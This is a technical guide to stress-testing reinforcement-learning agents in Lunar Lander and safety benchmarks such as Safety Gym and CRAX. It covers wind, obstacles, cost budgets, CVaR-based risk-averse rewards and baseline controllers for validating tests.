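- `StickyAction` sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the new one. This resembles an engine that is slow to switch on or off, while the 2020 test resembles one that cuts out.

`DelayObservation` delays the reward as well as the observation, so the tester's code for recording crashes should read the environment's state directly, not the delayed values the agent receives.

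### Testing a policy in stronger and stronger wind

One way to use the built-in wind is to train a policy without it, then raise the wind power in stages. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with a variant of DQN in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*.

| Wind power in the test | Average return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 256 |
| 10 | 242 |
| 15 | 193 |
| 20 | 113 |

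The policy lost little at a wind power of 10 and much more at 15 and 20. This may be because a side engine can still overcome the wind at 10, but not the strongest gusts at the higher settings. The study's margin of error for the average also grew from about 3 points to 14, so the results varied more between episodes.

The study does not give a crash rate for these flights, so the lower returns may reflect crashes, slow landings or badly placed ones.

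The study's main purpose was to test a hybrid method, which combines an old policy with a search through possible future actions in an up-to-date model of the environment. In Lunar Lander, the search did badly on its own, with negative scores even in still air. The hybrid scored the same as the old policy at every wind power, so it seems to have relied on that policy entirely.

Pettet and colleagues also changed the physics of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The learned policy kept its perfect score of 2,500 when they doubled gravity to 20, but its score fell to 22 when gravity was 50. A test therefore needs several levels of each disturbance, because one that stopped at 20 would have missed this failure.

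The effect of a disturbance may not increase steadily with its size. As the pole's mass increased, the policy's score rose from 500 at 1.0 kg to about 1,250 at 1.2 kg, then fell to 2 at 1.5 kg.

### Prescriptive policy learning in wind

*Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* gives a fuller picture of how agents land in wind, because it reports success rates, touchdown speeds and time-outs. It introduces prescriptive policy learning (PPL), which trains an agent without any reward. The designer instead supplies a recommended value for each of several quantities, such as the speed of descent at each height. After each action, the algorithm calculates how much closer the lander has come to the recommended value:

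$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde v - v)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde v - v')^2$$

Here *ṽ* is the recommended velocity, *v* is the velocity before the action and *v*′ is the velocity after it. Suppose the lander should be descending at 0.8 but is descending at 2.0. If firing the main engine slows it to 1.5, then δ = 0.72 − 0.245 = 0.475. Because δ is positive, training makes the agent more likely to fire the engine in that situation. For Lunar Lander, the method combines the vertical, horizontal and angular velocities into one score.

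The study compares PPL with DQN and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy while keeping each change small. PPO and DQN learned from the standard reward. Each method produced ten policies, one per training seed, and each policy flew 200 test episodes. Every method used the same test-episode seeds, so all the policies faced the same conditions.

The windy setting used LunarLander-v3 with a wind power of 5 and a turbulence power of 1.5. The wind is light, with a force of at most a tenth of the lander's weight, but the turbulence is at its default strength. The table gives the average success rate, followed by the standard deviation across the ten training seeds.

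| Method | Success without wind | Success with wind |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 100.0% ± 0.2 | 84.6% ± 3.0 |
| PPO | 98.8% ± 1.5 | 81.2% ± 26.3 |
| DQN | 57.2% ± 30.5 | 25.2% ± 28.0 |

An episode counted as a success if it ended with the lander at rest. A fourth method, a version of soft actor-critic, never learned to land even without wind, so its score of zero in the windy setting does not measure the effect of wind.

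#### What the averages hide

PPL's average success rate in wind is 3.4 percentage points higher than PPO's, but this gap is small compared with the variation between PPO policies. Two of the ten PPO training runs never reached 90% success. If eight policies succeeded in 94% of episodes and two in 30%, their average and spread would almost exactly match those in the table. In that case, most PPO policies would be better than a typical PPL policy, and two would be much worse.

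The better choice would then depend on how many policies the developer can train. Someone who trains several and tests each one might prefer PPO, while someone who can train only one might prefer PPL. PPL also learns much faster. Without wind, it first reached 90% success after about 20,000 steps, compared with 520,000 for PPO.

The equivalent figure for PPL in wind, about 29,000 steps, is less reliable. It marks when a policy first succeeded in 90% of the episodes in a 50-episode check, but the final policies succeeded in only 84.6%. A policy with a true success rate of 85% will pass such a check by luck about one time in five, and the study checked each policy repeatedly during training, which gave it more chances to pass.

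#### Time-outs and touchdown speeds

About half of PPL's failures in wind were time-outs in which the lander never reached the ground. Crashes and all other failures occurred in about 8% of episodes. Counting every failure as a crash would therefore make PPL look roughly twice as dangerous as it was.

The study also tested the PPL policies trained in the windless setting in wind, without retraining them. They succeeded in 72.5% of episodes, and most of the failures were again time-outs before touchdown. The recommended values may contribute to these time-outs because they specify a slow descent until the lander is above the pad, and if wind keeps pushing it away, it may stay in the air too long. The study gives this result only for PPL, so it does not show whether PPO policies would adapt better or worse to wind they had not met in training.

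Touchdown speeds give a different ranking from success rates. These are the median speeds of descent when a leg or the body first touched the ground:

| Method | Without wind | With wind |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 0.65 m/s | 0.74 m/s |
| PPO | 0.98 m/s | 0.56 m/s |

PPL landed more gently without wind, but PPO landed more gently with it. The PPL policies trained without wind touched down at 0.63 m/s in the windy test. These figures are all medians, so they do not show how hard the worst landings were.

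#### The eight-barrier course

The same study includes a simpler task in which the effect of wind is easier to see. An agent moves right at a constant speed and has to pass through gaps at random heights in eight barriers. It can push itself up, push itself down or do nothing. Wind changes its vertical speed at random on every step. At its strongest, the moderate wind has 30% of the effect of one push, and the strong wind has 60%.

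| Method | Success, moderate wind | Success, strong wind | Clearance, moderate wind | Clearance, strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.166 | 0.155 |
| PPO | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.112 | 0.107 |
| DQN | 87.1% | 96.6% | 0.097 | 0.087 |

Clearance is the agent's smallest distance from the edge of a gap, averaged over episodes. The largest possible value is 0.2, for an agent that passes through the exact centre of every gap. PPL and PPO have almost the same success rate, but PPL stays much further from the barriers.

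DQN appears to do better in strong wind than in moderate wind, probably because of chance differences between training runs. In moderate wind, its success rate had a standard deviation of 24.3 percentage points across training seeds, which is larger than the difference in success rate between the two winds. A tester who trained only one DQN policy in each wind could easily have concluded that stronger wind makes the course safer.

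The PPL policies trained in moderate wind also succeeded in every episode when tested in strong wind. But PPL never failed in these tests, so the course was too easy to show how much wind it could withstand.

### When one setting controls every disturbance

Some tests control all their disturbances with a single setting. In Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket simulation, this setting is weather severity, which ranges from 0 to 1. As it increases, the wind, turbulence and gusts become stronger, the sensors become noisier, the engine becomes less predictable, and the rocket may respond to commands up to two frames, or a thirtieth of a second, late.

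This design shows how performance changes as conditions get worse overall. The success rate stayed near 99% up to a severity of 0.6. It then fell to 96.3% between 0.6 and 0.8 and to 88.1% between 0.8 and 1. This is useful for deciding when to cancel a landing, since bad weather often brings several problems at once.

The design can't show which disturbance caused the failures, because long delays are more common when the weather is severe. The rocket succeeded in 97.8% of episodes with no delay and 88.3% with a two-frame delay. The success rate with a two-frame delay is almost identical to the rate for the most severe weather, as one would expect if the delay did no harm and only coincided with strong wind.

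Chowdhury and Joshi tried to separate the effects with logistic regression, which estimates how each variable is related to success while holding the others constant. It gives an odds ratio for each variable, which is the factor by which the odds of success change when that variable increases by one standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| Disturbance | Success with none | Success at the strongest level | Odds ratio |
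|---|---|---|---|
| Average wind speed | 98.8% | 68.1% | 0.24 |
| Turbulence | 98.8% | 85.0% | 0.96 |
| Delay | 97.8% | 88.3% | 0.97 |

Only wind speed is strongly related to failure. In the regression, turbulence and delay have little or no separate effect, although both appear harmful from the success rates alone.

The regression does not settle the matter, however. It also gives an odds ratio of 1.17 for gusts, which would mean that stronger gusts go with more successful landings. It is hard to believe that this effect is real, and more likely that the method could not fully separate disturbances that increase together. Chowdhury and Joshi describe the results as associations, not causes, and recommend changing one type of disturbance at a time, then testing combinations.

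### Changing one thing at a time, or several together

In a single-factor sweep, the tester varies one disturbance across several levels and keeps everything else at a baseline, as in the wind test by Pettet and colleagues. A sweep is easy to run and explain, and it shows the level at which a policy begins to fail, but it can't reveal dangers that arise only when disturbances occur together.

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen levels. Suppose a tester flies the same policy with and without wind, and with and without a delay in its observations, and finds these crash rates:

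| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| **No wind** | 1% | 2% |
| **Wind** | 3% | 15% |

On its own, wind adds 2 percentage points to the crash rate and delay adds 1. If the effects added up, the crash rate with both would be 4%. The actual rate is 15%, and the extra 11 points are called an interaction. It could occur because a delayed agent reacts to the wind only after the lander has drifted. Two single-factor sweeps would have missed the interaction because neither includes the bottom-right cell, which combines wind and delay.

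The existing Lunar Lander studies leave this question open. Gadgil and colleagues tested each disturbance alone and left combinations to future work. The PPL study compares a condition without wind or turbulence to one with both. Adding a condition with only wind and another with only turbulence would show which of them caused the drop in success and whether they interact.

The disadvantage of a factorial design is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Four disturbances need 16 conditions at two levels each, but 256 at four levels each. It is practical to start with single-factor sweeps, use them to choose one or two informative levels of each disturbance, and then test the combinations.

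The number of episodes needed to test combinations of disturbances is often less of an obstacle than it seems. Chowdhury and Joshi's 100,000 test episodes could have covered every combination of six disturbances at two levels each, with more than 1,500 episodes for each of the 64 combinations. But this factorial design covers only the levels the tester selects, and an opponent program that searches for harmful disturbances may find worse ones between those levels.

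Each condition should use the same test-episode seeds, so that the ground and the initial push match. Lunar Lander draws new random numbers for the engines at every step. If the tester's sensor noise draws from the same generator, flights with and without the noise will also differ in the random numbers their engines receive. Giving each added disturbance its own generator, with its own recorded seed, prevents this.

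## Adding obstacles, hazard zones and risky rewards

Unlike wind, a hazard gives the agent a choice. Researchers use two quite different kinds of test to find out what it does.

In an avoidance test, the agent can sense a danger, such as an obstacle or a forbidden area, and the tester counts how often the agent runs into it. In a gamble test, the agent can choose an option that has a high average reward but sometimes loses many points, and the tester records how often the agent chooses it. An agent may do well on one test and badly on the other, for example by avoiding every obstacle but taking every gamble.

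### Safety Gym

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, is the model for many later avoidance tests. Each environment combines one of three robots with one of three tasks:

- The robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and must learn to walk.
- The tasks are Goal (reach a series of positions), Button (press whichever button is highlighted) and Push (push a box to a series of positions).

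The designer then adds unsafe elements, which differ in how they respond to the robot:

| Element | What it is | Unsafe event |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard zone | A circle on the ground that the robot can drive through | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that moves when hit | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed barrier | Touching it |
| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |
| Wrong button | A button that is not the current goal | Pressing it |

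These differences affect what a test measures. Only the cost discourages a robot from driving through a hazard zone, but a pillar also blocks the robot's path, so even a robot that ignores the cost has a reason to go around the pillar. To avoid a gremlin, the robot may have to predict where the gremlin will be a moment later.

The robot senses its surroundings through simulated lidar, which gives separate readings for each kind of object, so the agent has to respond to vases and pillars but does not have to recognise them. The layout changes every episode, so the agent has to use these readings.

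#### What the experiments found

Ray and colleagues trained five methods on the 18 environments that contain unsafe elements, with three training seeds each. Each step that included an unsafe event had a cost of 1. Three of the methods had a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The other two, PPO and TRPO (an older algorithm that also limits the size of each policy change), received no information about the cost.

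Two of these three were Lagrangian methods, which train the policy to maximise

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here *J<sub>r</sub>* is the average return, *J<sub>c</sub>* is the average total cost per episode, *d* is the cost budget and λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. During training, λ rises when the average cost is over the budget and falls when it is under. The remaining method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

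The table shows each method's results as a fraction of PPO's, averaged over the 18 environments. Excess cost is how far the final average cost exceeds the budget.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

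The unconstrained agents earned high returns by behaving unsafely. The Lagrangian agents almost eliminated the excess cost, but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO stayed well over the cost limit, contradicting an earlier study in which it enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods.

Caution explains only part of the lost return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned an average return of zero, although the unconstrained agents learned to walk. A robot that never learns to walk will meet few hazards, so its low cost is weak evidence of caution. With Point, which is much easier to control, TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 39% of ordinary TRPO's return.

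Averaged over the three robots, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved about 45% of TRPO's return in the environments with some unsafe elements, but only 14% in those with many.

### CRAX

CRAX, the June 2026 benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, builds on Safety Gym's approach but also limits how a robot moves. Its costs come from five kinds of constraint:

- **Hazard:** the robot touches a solid obstacle or enters a hazard zone.
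- **Velocity:** the robot exceeds a speed limit.
- **Height:** the robot rises above a set height, as if under a low ceiling.
- **Contact:** a restricted limb touches the ground.
- **Boundary:** the robot leaves the permitted area.

For a solid obstacle, the cost is a fixed amount on each step with contact. For a round hazard zone, it depends on how far the robot has gone in:

$$c = c_{\text{prox}}\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{distance from the centre}}{\text{radius}}\right)$$

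If *c*<sub>prox</sub> is 1, a robot at the centre of the zone has a cost of 1 per step, while one that is nine-tenths of the way out has a cost of 0.1. A robot could therefore stay near the edge, at that distance, for 250 steps before it used up a budget of 25. With a yes-or-no cost of 1 for each step inside the zone, it would use up the budget in 25 steps. The graded cost suits a danger that weakens with distance, such as heat, but not a cliff edge.

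#### Speed

CRAX runs both the physics and the training on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues compared it on three tasks with Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym. CRAX reached between 340,000 and about a million simulated steps per second, while Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 on the same hardware. The full set of CRAX experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same experiments would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

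The difference is important for anyone counting rare collisions. Running 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps takes less than two minutes at a million steps per second, but about 83 minutes at 20,000.

#### Results

An agent can sometimes avoid hazards with little loss of performance. In one episode of Point Goal, where a robot has to reach as many targets as possible, an agent trained with PPO drove straight through the hazard zones and reached 33 targets. An agent trained with CRPO, a method that switches between raising the reward and reducing safety violations, drove around most of the zones and still reached 31.

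Across the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, the trade-off was sharper. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget in 96% of the combinations, but had the highest return of any safe method in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty when the policy breaks the constraint, had the highest safe return in eight combinations but stayed within the budget in only 71%. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, had the highest safe return in six and stayed within the budget in 83%.

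These safety percentages depend heavily on the exact cutoff. P3O went over the budget of 25 in seven combinations, with average costs between 25.2 and 29.0. PPO's cost exceeded 1,000 in one task, which counts the same as a cost of 25.2 in the percentage.

The results for Point Goal show why it helps to look at return and cost together:

| Method | Return, level 1 | Cost, level 1 | Return, level 3 | Cost, level 3 |
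|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | 25.7 | 192.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| PPOSauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | 52.7 | 191.0 |

At level 3, P3O and FOCOPS earned more than twice the return of PPO, even though PPO was free to ignore the hazards. This is more likely because PPO had not learned the task well than because it ignored the level's solid obstacles and got stuck. PPOSauté, which includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's observation, had almost the same cost as PPO and still earned twice the return. A tester who wants to measure how much safety constraints reduce return therefore needs a well-trained unconstrained agent for comparison.

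Some tasks were too easy or too hard to test caution. At level 1, PPO finished within the budget on two tasks without using any cost information. In the hardest version of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to move forward without letting restricted feet touch the ground, the methods that kept within the budget did so because their robots hardly moved, and all of them earned a return of 0.1 or less.

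Avoidance also became much harder when the agents had to learn from camera images. On three navigation tasks, they earned less reward and found it harder to stay within the budget. On the other five tasks, none of the four methods tested learned a useful policy, not even PPO, which had no constraint to satisfy.

### Putting solid obstacles into Lunar Lander

A designer who wants to add rocks to Lunar Lander has to change the collision shapes, the observations and the way the program records cost.

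#### Collision shapes

A rock needs a shape in the Box2D physics engine, such as a fixed circle or polygon. The lander collides only with objects in the same collision category as the ground. Box2D puts new objects in that category by default, but if the designer assigns a rock to a different category, the lander will fly through it.

The existing contact detector does not check what the lander has touched, which causes several problems:

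- If the lander's body touches a rock, the program ends the episode as a crash. A designer who wants the flight to continue has to limit this rule to contact with the ground.
- If a leg brushes against a rock, the program treats it as contact with the ground. The lander gains 10 points, and the wind stops until the leg comes away.
- If the lander comes to rest on top of a rock, it receives the +100 reward for landing.

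The designer can solve all three problems by labelling the rocks and writing separate rules for them. A hazard zone is simpler to add because it needs no collision shape. The program only has to compare the lander's position with the zone's edges at each step.

The layout also has to leave a usable route to the pad. The lander's body is about 1.1 units wide, with legs that stick out further, and the screen is 20 units wide. If the program places rocks at random, it should reject layouts that block the pad. It should also keep rocks away from the starting point, because the lander begins with a random push and needs time to regain control.

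#### Observations

None of the eight standard observation values describes a rock. If a rock moves between episodes and the agent cannot sense it, whether they collide depends mostly on chance.

One solution is to add the horizontal and vertical distance to the nearest rock, and its size, to the observation. Another is to imitate Safety Gym's lidar by dividing the space around the lander into, for example, 16 sectors. Each sector gets a value from 0 (no rock in range) to 1 (a rock touching the lander). Ray and colleagues tried to keep observation values small, and they represented angles by their sine and cosine, which avoids a sudden jump between 359 degrees and 0.

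The 16 extra values increase the agent's observation from eight values to 24, so a network trained on the standard task can't take them as input without changes. A tester can still run the old policy among the rocks by giving it only the original eight values. However, its collisions will then measure how often its usual route happens to cross a rock rather than its ability to avoid one.

#### Cost and reward

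Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, plus a combined cost, in the information dictionary. Lunar Lander leaves this dictionary empty, so a designer can add costs there in the same way. The designer has to decide whether the cost counts steps in contact or separate collisions. If a lander leans against a rock for one second, which is 50 steps, the cost is 50 by the first method and 1 by the second.

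The reward also matters. In Lunar Lander, flying around a rock lowers the score very little, because a detour leaves the total shaping reward unchanged and loses points only through extra fuel. Firing the main engine continuously for an extra second loses just 15 points. If hitting the rock ends the episode with −100, the ordinary reward already favours avoiding it, so a collision mainly shows a lack of skill.

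To test whether an agent will give up reward to avoid a hazard, the designer has to make the safe route earn less than the dangerous one. For example, the designer could place a hazard zone across the shortest route and deduct 0.5 points for every step of the flight. A two-second detour of 100 steps would then lose the agent 50 points.

### A random reward for landing on the right

Researchers who study risk-averse agents have modified Lunar Lander without adding any objects. A risk-neutral agent maximises its average return, while a risk-averse agent accepts a lower average to make bad results less likely or less severe.

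In *An Alternative to Variance*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) divided the ground into left and right sides at the middle of the landing pad. Landing on the left earned the usual reward, while landing on the right added a random number of points to it, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 90. They expected a risk-averse agent to land on the left as often as possible.

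They used this environment to test a new measure of risk, the Gini deviation. It is half the average difference between the returns of two independent episodes, ignoring the sign:

$$D(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|R_1 - R_2|$$

Doubling every reward doubles the Gini deviation but quadruples the variance. Variance-based methods are therefore sensitive to the scale of the rewards, and in Lunar Lander a successful landing brings a much larger reward than any other step. The four variance-based methods in the study failed to learn reasonable policies. The agent that used the Gini deviation earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often.

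*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) compared more measures of risk in the same kind of environment, with a standard deviation of 100. Agents trained with four of the measures, including the Gini deviation, landed on the left more than 80% of the time. Agents trained with two others, including the ordinary standard deviation, did so less than 60% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if they chose a side at random.

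### Conditional value at risk

Other studies define caution by the returns in the worst episodes instead of the spread of returns across all episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a chosen share of the worst episodes, such as the worst 20%. If a policy's two lowest returns in ten episodes are −100 and 180, its CVaR for the worst 20% is 40.

For returns that vary continuously, the definition is

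$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\right]$$

where α is the chosen share and *q*<sub>α</sub> is the return that separates the worst share α of episodes from the rest. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. A smaller α means a more cautious agent.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, trained agents to maximise CVaR, the average return over their worst 10% of episodes. They used the same Lunar Lander modification, again with a standard deviation of 100. This kind of training is slow because the basic method learns only from the worst episodes, which means three in a batch of 30.

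The MIX method combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, so that all episodes contribute to training. The agent learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. By the end of training, MIX earned about as much reward as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often.

### Adding 70 points to the gamble

All these versions have a weakness that *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out. Because the random reward averages zero, a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either side. It could land on the left every time and still have the highest possible average return. A high rate of left landings therefore does not prove that an agent is cautious.

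The earlier results still have some value because the experiments included risk-neutral agents for comparison and averaged over ten training seeds. But the environment itself did not require risk-averse and risk-neutral agents to behave differently. Mead and colleagues corrected this by adding 70 points to the random reward, so that landing on the right now gives a higher average reward.

#### Working out the bonus

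The new bonus has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 100. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

Here *z*<sub>α</sub> is the point on the standard normal curve with a share α of the area to its left, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. For the worst 5%, *z*<sub>α</sub> is −1.645 and φ is 0.1031, so the average bonus is

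$$70 - 100 \times \frac{0.1031}{0.05} \approx -136$$

For the worst 20%, *z*<sub>α</sub> is −0.842 and φ is 0.2800, which gives

$$70 - 100 \times \frac{0.2800}{0.20} = -70$$

The same calculation for the earlier design shows what the extra 70 points change:

| Outcomes included | Average bonus, earlier design (mean 0) | Average bonus, corrected design (mean 70) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 70 |
| Worst 20% | −140 | −70 |
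| Worst 10% | −175 | −105 |
| Worst 5% | −206 | −136 |

Landing on the left always gives a bonus of 0. In the corrected design, the expected bonus for landing on the right is 70, so a risk-neutral agent lands there. An agent that maximises its worst 20% of outcomes lands on the left, because the right is worth −70 by that measure. In the earlier design, the expected bonus is 0 on both sides, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either.

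An agent that maximises its worst 56% of outcomes would find the two sides equally attractive. The test can therefore separate a cautious agent from a risk-neutral one, but it can't distinguish degrees of caution. A designer could do so by varying the size of the bonus. With a mean of 140, for instance, the two sides are equally attractive to an agent that maximises its worst 20% of outcomes.

#### When crashes hide the gamble

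These figures describe only the bonus, but an agent's return also depends on how well it flies. Suppose a policy crashes in 5% of its episodes whichever side it chooses, scoring −100 each time, and a safe landing is worth 250 points before any bonus. The worst 5% of its episodes are then almost all crashes, so an agent that optimizes only for those episodes gains almost nothing by avoiding the gamble.

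The choice still affects the worst 20% of outcomes, where the policy's CVaR is about 162 if it lands on the left and about 100 if it lands on the right. A tester should therefore check the crash rate before concluding that an agent took the gamble because it was not cautious.

#### Results with the corrected reward

Mead and colleagues used the corrected environment to test a method they call return capping, which keeps every training episode but treats any return above a cap as equal to the cap. If the cap is 270 and a safe landing earns 270 points before any bonus, the average capped return is 270 on the left but only about 256 on the right, because returns above 270 are reduced to 270 while lower returns are unchanged. They prove that maximising the capped return gives a policy with the best possible CVaR, provided the cap is set correctly.

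They trained agents to maximise the CVaR of their worst 20% of episodes:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Return capping | Learned to land on the left without becoming too cautious to land well |
| PPO trained only on the worst 20% of episodes | Landed on the left, but flew very cautiously and stopped improving |
| Basic CVaR method | Did not find a successful policy |
| MIX | Became a risk-neutral policy |

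Return capping needed some help to achieve this. Its starting cap came from a risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 extra steps to train.

MIX had worked when the random reward averaged zero. Mead and colleagues suggest that it fails here because the risk-neutral part of the mixture now favours the right, directly opposing the cautious part. However, they gave MIX an already trained risk-neutral policy. In their 2024 study, Luo and colleagues had found that using a pre-trained policy in this way often leads to poor results with neural networks, and they trained both parts together instead. The comparison may therefore understate how well MIX can perform.

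#### A maze where caution takes longer

A maze can create the same conflict without a bonus if the safe route is longer. In one maze that Mead and colleagues used, the agent loses 1 point per step, and the short route passes through an area that has a guard in 20% of episodes. When present, the guard imposes a random penalty that averages 32 points. The agent therefore loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard when it takes the short route, but about 76 in the worst 5% of cases.

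An earlier version of this maze penalized the agent for only its first 32 steps. As a result, an agent that wandered without reaching the goal or meeting the guard had a better CVaR than one that took the short route. After Mead and colleagues removed that limit, all six of their return-capping runs found the long, safe route. Of six PPO runs trained on the worst episodes, two found it, one took the short route and three never reached the goal.

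### Adding noise at every step

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, replaced the random reward for landing with a random number of points on every step the lander spends to the right of the centre line, whether flying or on the ground. The number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the program limits it to between −6 and 6.

They made this change because they were studying dynamic risk, while the earlier studies dealt with static risk. Those studies applied CVaR to the total return of an episode. An agent that uses dynamic risk instead applies a risk measure at each step, to the next reward and the value of what follows. If a random reward arrives only at landing, this agent has little to react to during the flight.

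The noise is much smaller than in the earlier versions. Over 100 steps on the right, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 29 points, compared with 100 for a single landing in Mead and colleagues' version. The lander starts on the centre line with a random push, so even a very cautious agent may spend some time on the right before it can turn back.

Luo and Delage tested two new methods against a risk-neutral agent, with ten training seeds each. The better method used an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to results below it than to results above it. Its agent spent more of each episode on the left than the risk-neutral agent did and had a higher CVaR for the worst 20% of returns. The other method used dynamic CVaR, and its agent also favoured the left but performed slightly worse than the risk-neutral agent. An existing method based on PPO did not learn a reasonable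 policy.

The CVaR figures are rough because each comes from the three lowest returns in 15 episodes. The noise averages zero, so a risk-neutral agent again loses nothing by staying on the left, a problem that the extra 70 points had solved. Only the comparison between agents therefore provides evidence of caution.

### Why a risky reward differs from a collision

In all these versions of Lunar Lander, the two sides of the pad are physically the same. A lander that touches down gently on the right has made a perfect landing even if it draws a bonus of −136. The tests therefore measure how an agent responds to uncertainty about its score, which may be what a designer of a trading program needs to know, but not whether it avoids damage.

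Ray and colleagues object to defining safety by the risk of a low return, because this mixes task performance with safe behavior. If touching a rock adds to the safety cost but does not affect the reward, an agent can have an excellent CVaR and still hit rocks in every episode. But an agent trained to keep crashes within a budget has no reason to refuse the 70-point bonus.

A gamble test becomes more relevant to physical safety if the bad outcome is a crash. Suppose the usual pad is completely safe and pays 250 points, while a second pad pays 320 but stands close to a rock. A crash scores −100. If *p* is the chance of crashing at the second pad, a risk-neutral agent prefers it whenever

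$$320(1-p) - 100p > 250$$

An agent that maximises its average score will accept a crash rate of up to one in six for the extra 70 points offered by a second pad. An agent that maximises its average score over its worst 20% of episodes will accept a crash rate of only up to one in 30. An agent with a cost budget of 0.01 crashes per episode may crash at most once in 100 episodes on average, however many points the second pad offers.

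## Checking the test and separating training from test conditions

If a trained lander crashes in 30% of windy episodes, the cause may be the agent or the test. Some conditions make a safe landing impossible for any agent, and others include a danger the agent cannot detect. Before scoring any trained agent, a tester can find most of these problems with a few runs of very simple agents, which take little compute.

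### Running the hand-written lander first

Lunar Lander comes with a hand-written controller, the `heuristic` function in *lunar_lander.py*. It tilts the lander towards the pad by an amount that depends on the lander's horizontal position and velocity, up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees). It aims for a height proportional to the lander's horizontal distance from the pad, so the lander descends only as it gets closer. At each step, the controller fires the engine that corrects the larger of the two errors, in height or tilt, or no engine if both are small.

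A tester can use a simple program as a reference controller to check whether safe success is possible. If the program lands safely in a windy episode, a safe landing was possible with that ground, initial push and wind. The program reads only the standard observation values, so it has no information that a trained agent lacks.

A failure by the reference controller is weaker evidence. *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* reports that the hand-written lander controller succeeds in only 90% of standard episodes, so a success rate of 85% in a modified task would not mean the task had become much harder.

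*Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* shows that a task can be possible even when a reference controller fails it. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. A simple controller succeeded in every episode on the standard arm. Its success rate fell to 69% with added gravity, and to 59% with gravity, a random payload and other disturbances. These figures are for the best of seven controller settings. Policies trained with PPL succeeded in 99.3% and 95.2% of episodes in the same two conditions, so most of the episodes that the controller failed were possible.

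The controller failed because it pushed harder only when the arm was further from its target, so it could hold the arm up against gravity only by letting it sag. The hand-written lander controller has a similar weakness in wind. Holding position against the strongest default wind takes a lean of about 16 degrees, or 0.28 radians. When the lander is not drifting, the controller aims for a lean of half its horizontal position, so the lander would have to be at 0.56 to lean that far, well beyond the edge of the pad at 0.2. The wind usually changes direction before the lander settles that far out, but a tester who made the wind constant could see the controller fail in conditions that a better policy could handle.

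When the reference policy fails an episode, the tester can repeat it with the same test-episode seed and every other available policy. If any of them lands safely, that proves the episode is possible. If they all fail, the tester can check the physics, for example whether the engine can lift the lander at all. If it is still unclear whether a safe landing is possible, the tester can report the episode separately.

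### Idle, hovering and random agents

An idle agent, which does nothing at every step, falls about 9.4 units in Lunar Lander and hits the ground at roughly 14 units per second, so it should crash almost every time. Doing nothing is much safer in many other tasks. A Safety Gym robot that never moves will not enter a hazard zone or knock over a vase, although a moving gremlin may still hit it. If an idle agent has the lowest cost in a test, the tester should not rank agents by cost alone.

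In Lunar Lander, an agent that hovers looks safe without doing the task. A tester can make one by replacing the target height in the hand-written controller with a constant. In calm air, it should stay up until the time limit, with a crash rate near zero and no landings. Any scoring rule that ranks it above an agent that lands safely 99% of the time needs to change.

A random agent chooses each of the four actions equally often, so it fires the main engine on about a quarter of steps. That is less than half of what it needs to stay up, so it usually crashes too. A trained agent that does no better than this has probably learned nothing useful about the task.

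For a test with rocks, the hand-written lander is a better baseline than a random agent because it flies well but cannot sense rocks. If it hits a rock in 4% of episodes, a trained agent that senses and avoids every rock would lower the rate by only 4 percentage points. The tester should then move the rocks closer to the usual route to make avoidance easier to measure.

### What the agent can know about the hazard

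The meaning of a failure also depends on what information the agent had:

| Hazard | What the agent can know | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
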